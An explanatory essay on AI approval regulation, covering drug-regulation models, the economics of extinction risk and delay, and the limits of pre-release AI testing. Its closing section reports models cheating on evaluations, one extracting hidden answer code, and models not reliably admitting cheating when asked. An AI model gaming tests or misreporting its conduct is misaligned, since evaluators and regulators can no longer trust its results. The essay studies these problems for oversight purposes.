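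*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a useless drug earns an average profit of up to $800 million if the FDA approves it. At a threshold of 2.5%, testing such a drug is worth at most $20 million to its maker. At 27.9% the maximum is $223 million, probably more than most trials cost. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs. This can conflict with Lo's rule, because drugs for deadly cancers often sell at very high prices. Companies would have less reason to test useless drugs, though, if insurers refused to pay for weak ones.

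Companies would also have less reason to test thoroughly. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the regulator chooses the size of the trial, but in practice companies have a large say in it. At the model's threshold for pancreatic cancer, a company with a working drug would have a 90% chance of passing with about 450 patients per group, instead of the 1,027 recommended in the model. The smaller trial would reveal much less about side effects.

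Looser rules probably bring more good products and more bad ones, as Rogers's results for medical devices suggest. It would therefore be unwise to base policy on the disease table without considering how companies would respond.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models one kind of response. In the model, a company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. It can run up to two experiments, whose results the regulator also sees, and after each one it can apply for approval, continue or give up. Experiments and applications both cost money. Both sides prefer better products, but the regulator has a higher standard.

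Suppose the company's private information is equivalent to ten earlier tests, with four successes for a strong product and three for a weak one. The regulator wants an expected success rate above 41%. After one more success, the strong product's rate is 5/11, or 45%, and the weak product's is 4/11, or 36%. The weak product needs a second success to reach 5/12, or 42%. A regulator that sees only one success cannot tell whether the product is strong or weak, so it also has to consider why the company applied when it did.

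How strict the regulator should be depends on how much experiments cost the company. Experiments are expensive for a small company, so if it applies after little testing, the regulator suspects that it is trying to save money on a weak product and refuses more often. If the same company has paid for a long series of tests, the regulator infers that it believes in the product. A large company can test cheaply, so a late application suggests that its early results were poor.

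| | Large company (cheap experiments) | Small company (expensive experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies after little testing | More false approvals | More false refusals |
| Applies after long testing | More false refusals | More false approvals |

The model also predicts more false approvals when applying is more expensive, because the regulator treats an expensive application as a sign of quality and approves more applications. Delays to good products are more likely when the regulator starts out pessimistic. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products, but it cannot reliably screen out those just below its standard.

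Carpenter and Ting tested the model on about 25 years of FDA approvals. Using two measures of false approval, they found that larger companies had fewer false approvals under the conditions where the model predicts this. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because they had to restrict the data in several ways to match those conditions, and such choices make it easier to find a pattern. The model's predictions about false refusals are much harder to check, because the records show what went wrong with approved drugs but not whether refused drugs would have worked.

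### How long a company keeps testing

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for its own research and can stop at any time. The company and the regulator both see the results as they come in and update their estimate of the chance that the drug is good. The company applies once this estimate is high enough for approval and gives up if it falls too low to justify more spending. A higher approval standard makes success less likely and more expensive, so the company gives up sooner.

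They compare three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of the FDA. In the first, the company can apply only once, and the regulator must decide on the evidence it has. The regulator approves the drug if it probably does more good than harm, so the company stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches that point. In the second, which resembles the 1938 law, the regulator can always ask for more research. In the third, which resembles the system after 1962, the regulator commits to a standard in advance.

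In an invented example, 30 of 100 candidate drugs are good, and a bad drug does 1.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. Net benefit therefore counts each good drug approved as 1 and each bad one as −1.5, and the regulator breaks even when approving a drug with a 60% chance of being good.

| Arrangement | Regulator approves at | Company gives up at | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs abandoned | Net benefit to patients |
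|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company applies once | 60% | 10% | 24 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Regulator commits to a standard | 80% | 15% | 18.5 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Regulator can always ask for more | 90% | 20% | 12.9 | 1.4 | 17.1 | 10.7 |

The abandoned drugs never reach the regulator, so they would not appear in a count of refusals. Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator should always commit to a standard rather than keep the right to ask for more evidence. A promise not to raise the standard later persuades the company to keep testing drugs whose early results were disappointing, and the regulator loses little by approving slightly sooner. So a reviewer who habitually asks for another year of data, as Schmidt described, also discourages companies that have not yet applied.

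If research cost nothing and waiting did no harm, company control would produce no false refusals but too many false approvals, and a committed regulator would make neither mistake. When research costs money, good drugs are abandoned too often under all three arrangements, but least often when the company has control. Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, a regulator that cares only about patients sets too strict a standard because it ignores what the company gains from approval. It therefore makes fewer false approvals than would be best for society. They conclude that giving the company control is best for society when research is expensive enough.

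That conclusion depends on counting the company's profit as part of the benefit to society. In the basic model, patients never do better when the company has control, and in the example they gain nothing, because the harm from the 16 bad drugs cancels the benefit of the 24 good ones. People who think a regulator should put patients first can accept the case for committing to a standard but not the case for company control.

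In an extension of their model, Henry and Ottaviani let the regulator count the cost of research and the company's profit as well as patients' health. The regulator then sometimes does better by committing to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, to stop companies from testing unpromising drugs on volunteers. The basic model also assumes that a company earns the same from a bad drug as from a good one, which Merck's experience with Vioxx contradicts. A company that expects lawsuits over a bad drug has its own reason to continue testing, so its interests are closer to the regulator's than in the model.

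## How a catastrophic and irreversible loss changes the calculation

The basic rule is to approve when the probability p of serious harm is below B / (B + L), and it also applies to a product that could kill people who never used it or do irreparable damage. But when the possible loss L is enormous, the limit on p is so low that the decision depends on how much a test can reveal and how much anyone would learn by waiting, neither of which the rule includes.

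### What a passed test is worth

A test is useful because it changes p. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety. In odds, the basic rule says to approve when the odds of harm are below B / L. A harmful product passes the test with a probability of 1 − sensitivity, since sensitivity is the share of harmful products that the test flags. A safe product passes with a probability of 1 − false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

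odds of harm after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate).

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a loss 1,000 times as large as its benefit, and the test wrongly flags 10% of safe products. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99 and have to fall below 1 to 1,000, so the regulator should release the product after a pass only if

(1/99) × (1 − sensitivity) / 0.9 < 1/1,000,

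which requires a sensitivity above about 91%. A test that catches 80% of harmful products sounds good, but after a pass the probability of harm is still 0.22%. Counting the benefit as 1, release would then be worth about −1.2 on average. With a 95% sensitivity it would be worth about 0.4.

The table gives the lowest sensitivity that makes a pass good enough, with the false alarm rate kept at 10%.

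| Chance of harm before the test | Loss 100 times the benefit | Loss 1,000 times the benefit | Loss 10,000 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No test needed | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 11% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.2% | 99.92% |

A test that flags 10% of harmful products and 10% of safe ones can't distinguish them, so the entries of 10% and 11% describe products that were almost acceptable without a test. In the other entries, a tenfold increase in either the loss or the chance of harm cuts the maximum acceptable share of harmful products that the test misses to about a tenth.

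The false alarm rate affects what a pass means much less than sensitivity does. Raising it from 10% to 50% raises the required sensitivity only from 91% to 95%. A higher rate does cause more false refusals, but even a good test produces many. Out of 1,000 products like the one above, 10 are harmful and 990 are safe. A test with 91% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate flags about nine of the harmful ones and 99 of the safe ones, so about 11 out of 12 refusals are wrong. The regulator is still right to refuse all the flagged products, because refusing them gives up benefits worth 99 and avoids losses worth 9,000. When the possible loss is this large, a high share of false refusals does not show that the regulator is too strict.

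Several weaker tests can replace one strong test. In this example, two tests that each catch 72% of harmful products, with the same false alarm rate, are enough if the second test is no more likely to miss a product that the first one missed. That is a strong assumption when both tests look for the same warning signs. A test's sensitivity is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches more than 91% of harmful products, an evaluator would have to try it on at least 32 products known to be harmful and see it catch all of them. AI evaluators have no such collection of catastrophic models, so they have to use substitutes.

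### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be better to wait even when going ahead looks worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people will know more about the area's value in a few years, preserving it for now lets them use that knowledge to decide. Someone who just compares the average value of the two choices will develop too readily, even if they don't mind risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

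Suppose a product has a benefit of 100, a 1% chance of causing a loss of 2,000, and a delay cost of 10. The 1% chance is below the approval threshold of 100 / 2,100, or 4.8%, so the product qualifies for approval under the basic rule.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 | 79 |
| Wait until the truth is known, then release only if safe | 0.99 × 90 | 89.1 |
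| Release now, and stop any harm after 5% of the loss | 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 | 98 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release anyway | 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 2,000 | 69.1 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting for the truth is better still. In general, waiting for full knowledge beats releasing now when

(1 − p) × delay cost < p × L.

Here waiting is the better choice for any delay cost up to about 20. It is still the better choice as long as it reveals at least about half of the harmful products.

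With these numbers, releasing now is better than waiting if someone can stop the harm before about half of the loss has happened. This is why it mattered that regulators could ground the 737 MAX but could not undo a meltdown. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can likewise switch it off, though perhaps not before it has done damage. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can withdraw it.

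### Learning with time or learning from use

Economic models of AI that include these ideas reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has discovered, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, its timing is random, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If it happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back.

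In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry should adopt a new technology once the damage it might do there falls below a limit. That limit rises as a disaster comes to seem less likely and as the new technology pulls ahead of the old one. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage in each industry is between one and five times its output, and half the industries using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

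| When should industries adopt? | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first industries | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all industries | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All industries | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster improvement in a technology is a reason to start adopting it earlier in the safest industries but to finish adopting it later. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, so being unable to stop using it is more dangerous. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more compared with the next few years, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit.

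The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% comes from doubling a figure of about 10% from a survey of AI experts, who were asked about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something similarly bad. The disaster in the model is much milder, since the economy survives it. The more important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. This favors waiting, because people learn as much as they would by using the technology, without the danger.

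Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could fix this, but setting it would require a lot of information. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a fixed date, and show that some rule of this type is always better than none. Such a rule is a kind of approval power over uses instead of products.

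*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that the more they use it, the more likely they are to find out. Suppose that in each of the model's two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Gans's equations then give the highest probability of harm at which it is worth starting to use AI.

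| What happens in the first period | Start using AI if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 10% |
| Use can reveal harm, and people can stop | 17% |
| Use can reveal harm, but people cannot stop | 12%, with only partial use above 5.5% |

(The manuscript prints higher limits, equivalent to 21% and 14%, for the last two cases. At those probabilities its own equations give a negative expected value.)

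If people can stop using AI, it is worth accepting a small expected loss from early use in the first period to learn whether it is harmful. If they cannot stop, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should hold back somewhat, while a moderately pessimistic one should allow a little use to learn from. He also considers lab learning, in which researchers can discover harm without releasing anything. Regulators then don't need to hurry in order to learn, and if people cannot stop using AI, there is a reason to wait.

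The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with the effect of AI on how students learn. That seems right, but people do not automatically learn from using a technology. European doctors learned almost nothing about stents by using them, because nobody kept the right records. For catastrophic risks, learning from use works only if smaller accidents happen first and someone acts on the warning.

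A later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), models the choice between rules set in advance and liability after harm occurs. It finds that liability is often better, because companies then take possible harm into account without the regulator having to ban anything. The model mostly covers harms no more than twice as large as the gain from one step of technical progress. Liability suits harms of that size, but it cannot deter a company from risking a loss far larger than everything the company owns.

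### Trading extinction risk for growth

None of these models includes the possibility that everyone dies. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. An American's year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Using AI for one more year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. Continuing is worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

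How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number for risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that total wellbeing never passes a ceiling.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
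|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, one more year of AI brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so stopping immediately is best at every level of risk aversion. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", so the model can't settle whether to stop, but it does show how much the decision depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

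In the model, there is a limit to the risk of death people should accept, even if AI could make them infinitely rich. With a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for any amount of money. With a risk aversion of 3, wellbeing can never exceed 6.5, and the limit falls to about one in 13.

Longer lives differ from higher incomes because an additional year of life does not lose its value in the way that an additional dollar does. Jones finds that if AI led to cures that lowered the death rate, large extinction risks could be acceptable even to people with high risk aversion. A person with 40 years left who could have 80 would gain expected years of life by accepting any risk of immediate death below 50%.

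### Counting the deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea to its limit. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He now compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would find medical treatments that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence lengthens the average life if

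(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below 97%. This is the basic approval rule with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. Extinction looks like a moderate loss in this calculation because it costs each living person only the years they had left, and nobody else counts.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk while people wait. The average person has a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for that. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version of the paper he posted on a forum, gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress.

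| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19% if research cuts it by a tenth each year, or about 3% if research halves it each year. The delays are short when safety work is slow because waiting achieves little. Waiting is a mistake for the same reason in the option value example when nobody learns anything.

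For a regulator, Bostrom's most relevant distinction is between the time before a superintelligence is built and the time between building and releasing it. He assumes that safety research advances fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. In most of his cases the best policy is to pause at that point for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, developers also run tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best release date then depends on the results, so the developer launches quickly if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom remarks that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results decide, which is the purpose of a veto.

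The 97% figure depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. With the 3% discount rate that Philipson and his colleagues used for drugs, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops to 44%. Even without discounting, that risk is 33% if the treatments add only 20 years to people's lives. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

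Readers of the forum version objected most strongly to counting only people now alive. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this as the correct moral view, only as one part of a more complicated one. Another reader defended counting only the living, arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. People probably do behave this way, but it does not follow that a government should give future generations no weight. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work, which counted future generations, reached the opposite conclusion, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be reasonable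 for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to the paper, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper supports acceleration less than either side suggests. Its method favors waiting more than two years if the initial risk is 20% and safety work progresses fairly quickly. The 1,400 years are also the benefit of a superintelligence that works, whereas a regulator would usually decide about one model at a time. Refusing one model for six months delays only what that model adds to existing ones, which is a far smaller benefit.

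### Tiny probabilities and disputed ones

A large enough loss can outweigh any benefit, however unlikely the loss is. If the loss L were infinite, the approval threshold would be zero, and a regulator would have to refuse everything because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. But any AI model might also have a tiny chance of preventing an extinction, so the same reasoning can justify approving everything and by itself gives a regulator no guidance.

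Putting a number on L removes much of the problem. If only living people count, extinction would lose about 8 billion × 40 years, or 320 billion life-years. At $100,000 each, that is $32 quadrillion. For an AI model with $100 billion of benefits, the threshold is therefore a risk of about one in 320,000. A one-in-a-billion risk has an expected loss of $32 million, which is trivial by comparison with the benefits. If the calculation also includes a thousand times as many future people, the threshold falls to about one in 320 million, and the one-in-a-billion risk is no longer negligible. Much of the disagreement about tiny probabilities is therefore about how much future generations should count.

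The calculation also shows that a test alone can achieve little. With a loss 320,000 times the benefit and a 1% chance of harm before the test, the test would have to catch 99.97% of harmful models. If the chance of harm before the test is one in 100,000, catching 72% is enough. So a regulator that takes extinction seriously needs other evidence that the model is very unlikely to be dangerous, such as proof that it lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm. Aviation regulators can calculate tiny probabilities from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable data for a catastrophe caused by AI.

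Estimates of that risk differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues for a worldwide ban, think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. These estimates cover AI as a whole, but a regulator deciding about one model needs to know how much its release would add to the risk. That figure is smaller and even harder to estimate.

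If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit and the test has a 10% false alarm rate, the test would need to catch 76% of harmful models at the forecasters' probability of 0.38%, and 97% at the specialists' 3%. A regulator who finds both groups equally believable should average the probabilities, which gives 1.7% and a required sensitivity of 95%. This is close to the stricter requirement because expected loss is proportional to probability, so the higher estimate contributes most of it. Regulators should therefore take the pessimists into account even when experts disagree, but they should not simply adopt the highest estimate, since the average also depends on how believable each one is.

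A single large harm, as with Vioxx, can cancel the gains from years in which a policy looked safe, so a clean record does not settle the dispute.

### When refusal is irreversible too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tries to separate the sensible part of precaution from the part that justifies refusing anything. He defends paying extra to avoid a harm that nobody could undo, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave. But he adds that irreversibility alone does not settle much, because every loss is in a sense irreversible, including the money spent on avoiding it. The decision should depend on how large the loss is and how much flexibility remains. For catastrophes, he argues that officials should consider the worst case even when it is unlikely, partly because people tend to treat small risks as zero, and may reasonably pay a premium to avoid it, as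 people do for insurance. But officials have to look for catastrophes on both sides, since a precaution can also cause one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stronger form of precaution in the same year. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case if nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst case is unacceptable, and taking the chance would gain little. The last condition is the hardest to apply to AI. It may hold for a short delay to one model, which postpones a modest improvement by a few months. It does not hold for a permanent ban if superintelligence could do even a fraction of what Bostrom hopes.

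Sunstein's advice to look at both sides matters because delaying AI could raise other risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases and other dangerous technologies. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI accounts for a large part of it, and tends to increase the total otherwise.

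The more immediate worry is that a less careful developer will take the lead. In the option value example, waiting to learn the truth was worth 89.1 and releasing now was worth 79. Suppose a rival might cause the same loss of 2,000 during the wait, and a careful company could have prevented it by releasing first. Waiting is then worse if it adds more than about half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Because this margin is small, a regulator who refuses a model should ask who will release a similar one and when. But the argument works only if releasing the careful company's model makes the rival less dangerous. If it just encourages the rival to hurry, approval increases the danger from both companies.

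Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people are unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might exempt the military and push AI work towards weapons. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He doesn't say how likely any of these is, and they don't apply equally to every kind of delay. In the forum version, he prefers that a leading company use up its own lead to take extra care, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that leads are currently only a few months, which limits how much safety work could be done during such a pause. He writes that a rule allowing release only once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that it would be difficult to specify the standards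 precisely enough.

Approving models individually avoids some of these dangers because it stops a release rather than all research. The developer can keep studying the model while it waits for approval, which is when Bostrom expects safety work to achieve the most. But this approach does not address the danger from models that a company uses only internally or that escape during testing.

Regulators and governments can also reduce the risk directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value Americans appear to put on their own lives, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national output each year, depending on how effective the spending is. His full model supports spending at least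 1% a year in most of the cases he considers, without counting future generations. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's earlier model and allows for safety progress during a pause. In a corrected version of its code from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Better safety research and better tests both reduce the number of good models that a regulator has to refuse, because more progress is made during a wait and passing a test is stronger evidence of safety.

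## What pre-release tests of AI models can tell a regulator

A regulator with a veto over AI models would have to base its decisions on test results. Drug regulators can do this because the system around them makes trials informative and hard to avoid. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that make this possible and asked which of them frontier AI meets. The tests and accidents of 2026 have since provided some of the answers.

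### What drug approval takes for granted

A drug is the same molecule in the trial, the factory and the patient, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of people who took it. An AI model is easier to change. Its developer keeps training it, customers can train it further on their own data, and the software around it can give it new tools. Any of these can change how dangerous the model is, and Carpenter and Ezell find no clear rule for when an altered model becomes a new one that needs its own approval.

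Even versions of a model from the same developer can differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer version succeeded six times in ten and the earlier one three times. Chance could easily explain that gap, but the newer version also broke into a simulated industrial system that no earlier model had broken into.

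Regulators also know who makes drugs. The same is roughly true of frontier AI for now, because training a model costs so much that few companies can do it. That changes when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then modify and run the model, and most of those people could not test it properly. In 2026 AISI found that recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that they might not match the latest advances so quickly. If they do, requiring a few leading companies to get approval would delay a dangerous ability by only a few months, unless other countries had similar rules.

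The harms of drugs are mostly familiar, and many occur often enough in trials to be measured with ordinary statistics. The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened. Evaluators look for them by red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave, which finds only the problems they think to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change.

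Drug trials are also hard to hide, because a company needs permission to test a new drug on people. AI companies still do much of their testing privately, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. AISI often sees models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand them. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic might stop providing models to AISI. AISI has since tested a newer OpenAI model with its safeguards off, presumably with OpenAI's help, so access continues but is voluntary.

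Outside testers can also face limits on what they publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish a report on one of OpenAI's models. METR (2026) says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

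A company can hardly sell a new drug in secret, because insurers and doctors have to know about it, but an AI developer could train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell think the huge amount of computing needed for training could reveal such a project, at least while training remains that expensive. Someone would still have to check what the developer did with the model. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and there is no comparable workforce for examining AI developers.

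A regulator's veto helps to enforce testing. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Companies have much less reason to finish a study once they can sell the product. A veto would give AI developers a reason to test before release, but the regulator would still have to know which tests to ask for. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe perhaps the greatest obstacle. They think this knowledge could develop over time, as it did for drugs, but they admit that a severe accident could come first.

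### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

One fear is that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a clinical trial of this risk. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

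Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could explain that difference. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

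A regulator could conclude that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in completion from about 19% to 40%. The results are consistent with a completion rate of about 2% to 17% for people using AI, so they rule out a rise that large.

These results do not rule out that AI helped. Because so few people finished, the trial's sensitivity, or chance of detecting a real effect, was only 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. If such a trial wrongly flags at most 5% of useless models, a negative result reduces the odds that a model has the doubling effect by only about a third. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 900 participants to detect a doubling 91% of the time, the sensitivity needed in the earlier example of a loss 1,000 times the benefit.

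Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and these tasks would make success less likely. But they had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and a determined person might learn to get more out of them.

The trial ended in August 2025, and the models were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the participants switched to them partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A regulator could not use the results to approve a model from late 2026, but it could use the method and the success rate without AI to plan a better trial.

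The trial also gives reason not to rely on written tests or expert opinion. Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core sequence, but both predictions were too high. A regulator who refused the 2025 models on such evidence might have made a false refusal, but the trial was too small to settle this.

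### Tests that models cheat on or outgrow

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and its estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on how it counts the attempts that involved cheating.

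| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a regulator refused every model with an estimate above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if METR counted cheating as failure, but not if METR left it out or counted it as success. The right way to count cheating depends on which danger the regulator is worried about. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown that it can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, which matters if the regulator is worried about cyberattacks.

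METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement is reasonable, but a regulator who accepted it would be trusting data from the company under review.

More than one evaluator has found models cheating on tests. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Evaluators can correct for the cheating they find, but nobody knows how much they miss.

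AISI's harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on one of them in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's ability, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. AISI has also found that models solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a model may fail only because it was given too little.

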